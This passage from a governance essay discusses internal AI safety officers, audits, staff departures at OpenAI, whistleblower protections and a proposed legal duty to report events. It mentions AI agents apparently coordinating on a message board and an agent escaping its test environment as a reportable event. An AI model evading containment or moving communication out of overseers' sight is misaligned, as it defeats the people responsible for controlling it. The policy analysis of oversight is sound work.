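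Few organisations seem to have turned to their auditors for this. In the IAPP's survey, only 25% named audit or internal control among the functions with AI governance duties, less than half the share that named privacy. Anthropic has a partial substitute, since it commits to regular internal reviews and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures. By design, the outside review doesn't examine whether those procedures produced good results, so a company could pass it even if its monitors ran on schedule but missed every problem.

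### Will insiders bend to commercial pressure?

The obvious objection to an internal officer is that the company pays them. Staff at AI companies often also hold shares, so an officer who delays a profitable model may lose both money and colleagues' goodwill. OpenAI's history lends the objection some support. Jan Leike, who helped lead its work on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned in 2024 and complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of highly capable AI remained.

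The departures continued in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists the heads of ethics and safety systems among those who had left. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI insists that the team remains. People leave for many reasons, so these departures don't prove that the company overruled them. But an officer needs time to build authority, and high turnover makes that difficult.

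In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking information to the press and say they believe their contacts with outside organisations were part of their jobs. Their account alone can't settle whether the dismissals were fair. Either way, they are right that staff will have fewer conversations if they don't know which ones could get them dismissed.

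A rule like the GDPR's protection against dismissal would have helped an officer in this position only a little, because a company can claim another reason for the dismissal, such as a breach of confidentiality. The rule also doesn't protect engineers, and the officer depends on their willingness to report what they see.

### Auditors, whistleblowers and a regulator to call

One reply to the objection is to bring in outsiders. A company can't easily deny them a promotion for reporting bad news, but it may withdraw their access. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve what METR published. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers could at least take it into account. Anthropic's policy addresses part of the problem by excluding reviewers with a financial interest in the company and treating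 those who depend entirely on AI companies' business as unsuitable. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help more, because a company won't be able to respond to criticism by going without an auditor.

Outside auditors also need to know where to look, and employees can tell them. Anthropic lets staff anonymously report possible violations of its policy and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, a board member must be among the possible recipients. The company also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules are sensible, but Anthropic wrote them and can change them.

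Legal protection is firmer but has gaps. California's SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report certain dangers or violations to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable colleagues. An employee who reports a danger must reasonably believe that it is specific and substantial and results from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who saw the agents' message board in May might have struggled to show that. SB 53 also doesn't list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients, though safety researchers may need to talk to them every day. In the EU, whistleblower law covers breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has run a channel for anonymous reports since November 2025.

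Whistleblower laws rely on somebody taking a personal risk. It would be better if contacting a regulator were an ordinary part of the officer's job. A DPO can already consult the data protection authority without waiting for a scandal. The leading AI laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks, as OpenAI acknowledges, so an officer who calls a regulator today may find that no rule has been broken. A legal duty to report specific events, such as an agent escaping its test environment, would give the officer something definite to report.

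Britain already uses a stronger version of this in finance. A bank must appoint an officer to receive staff reports of suspected money laundering. If the officer shares the suspicion, they must report it to the National Crime Agency, and failing to do so can be a crime. An officer with that duty doesn't have to persuade the chief executive first, and has a personal reason not to give in to pressure. A similar duty for AI would need a narrow list of reportable events, because an officer who feared prosecution over every odd result would overwhelm the regulator with reports.
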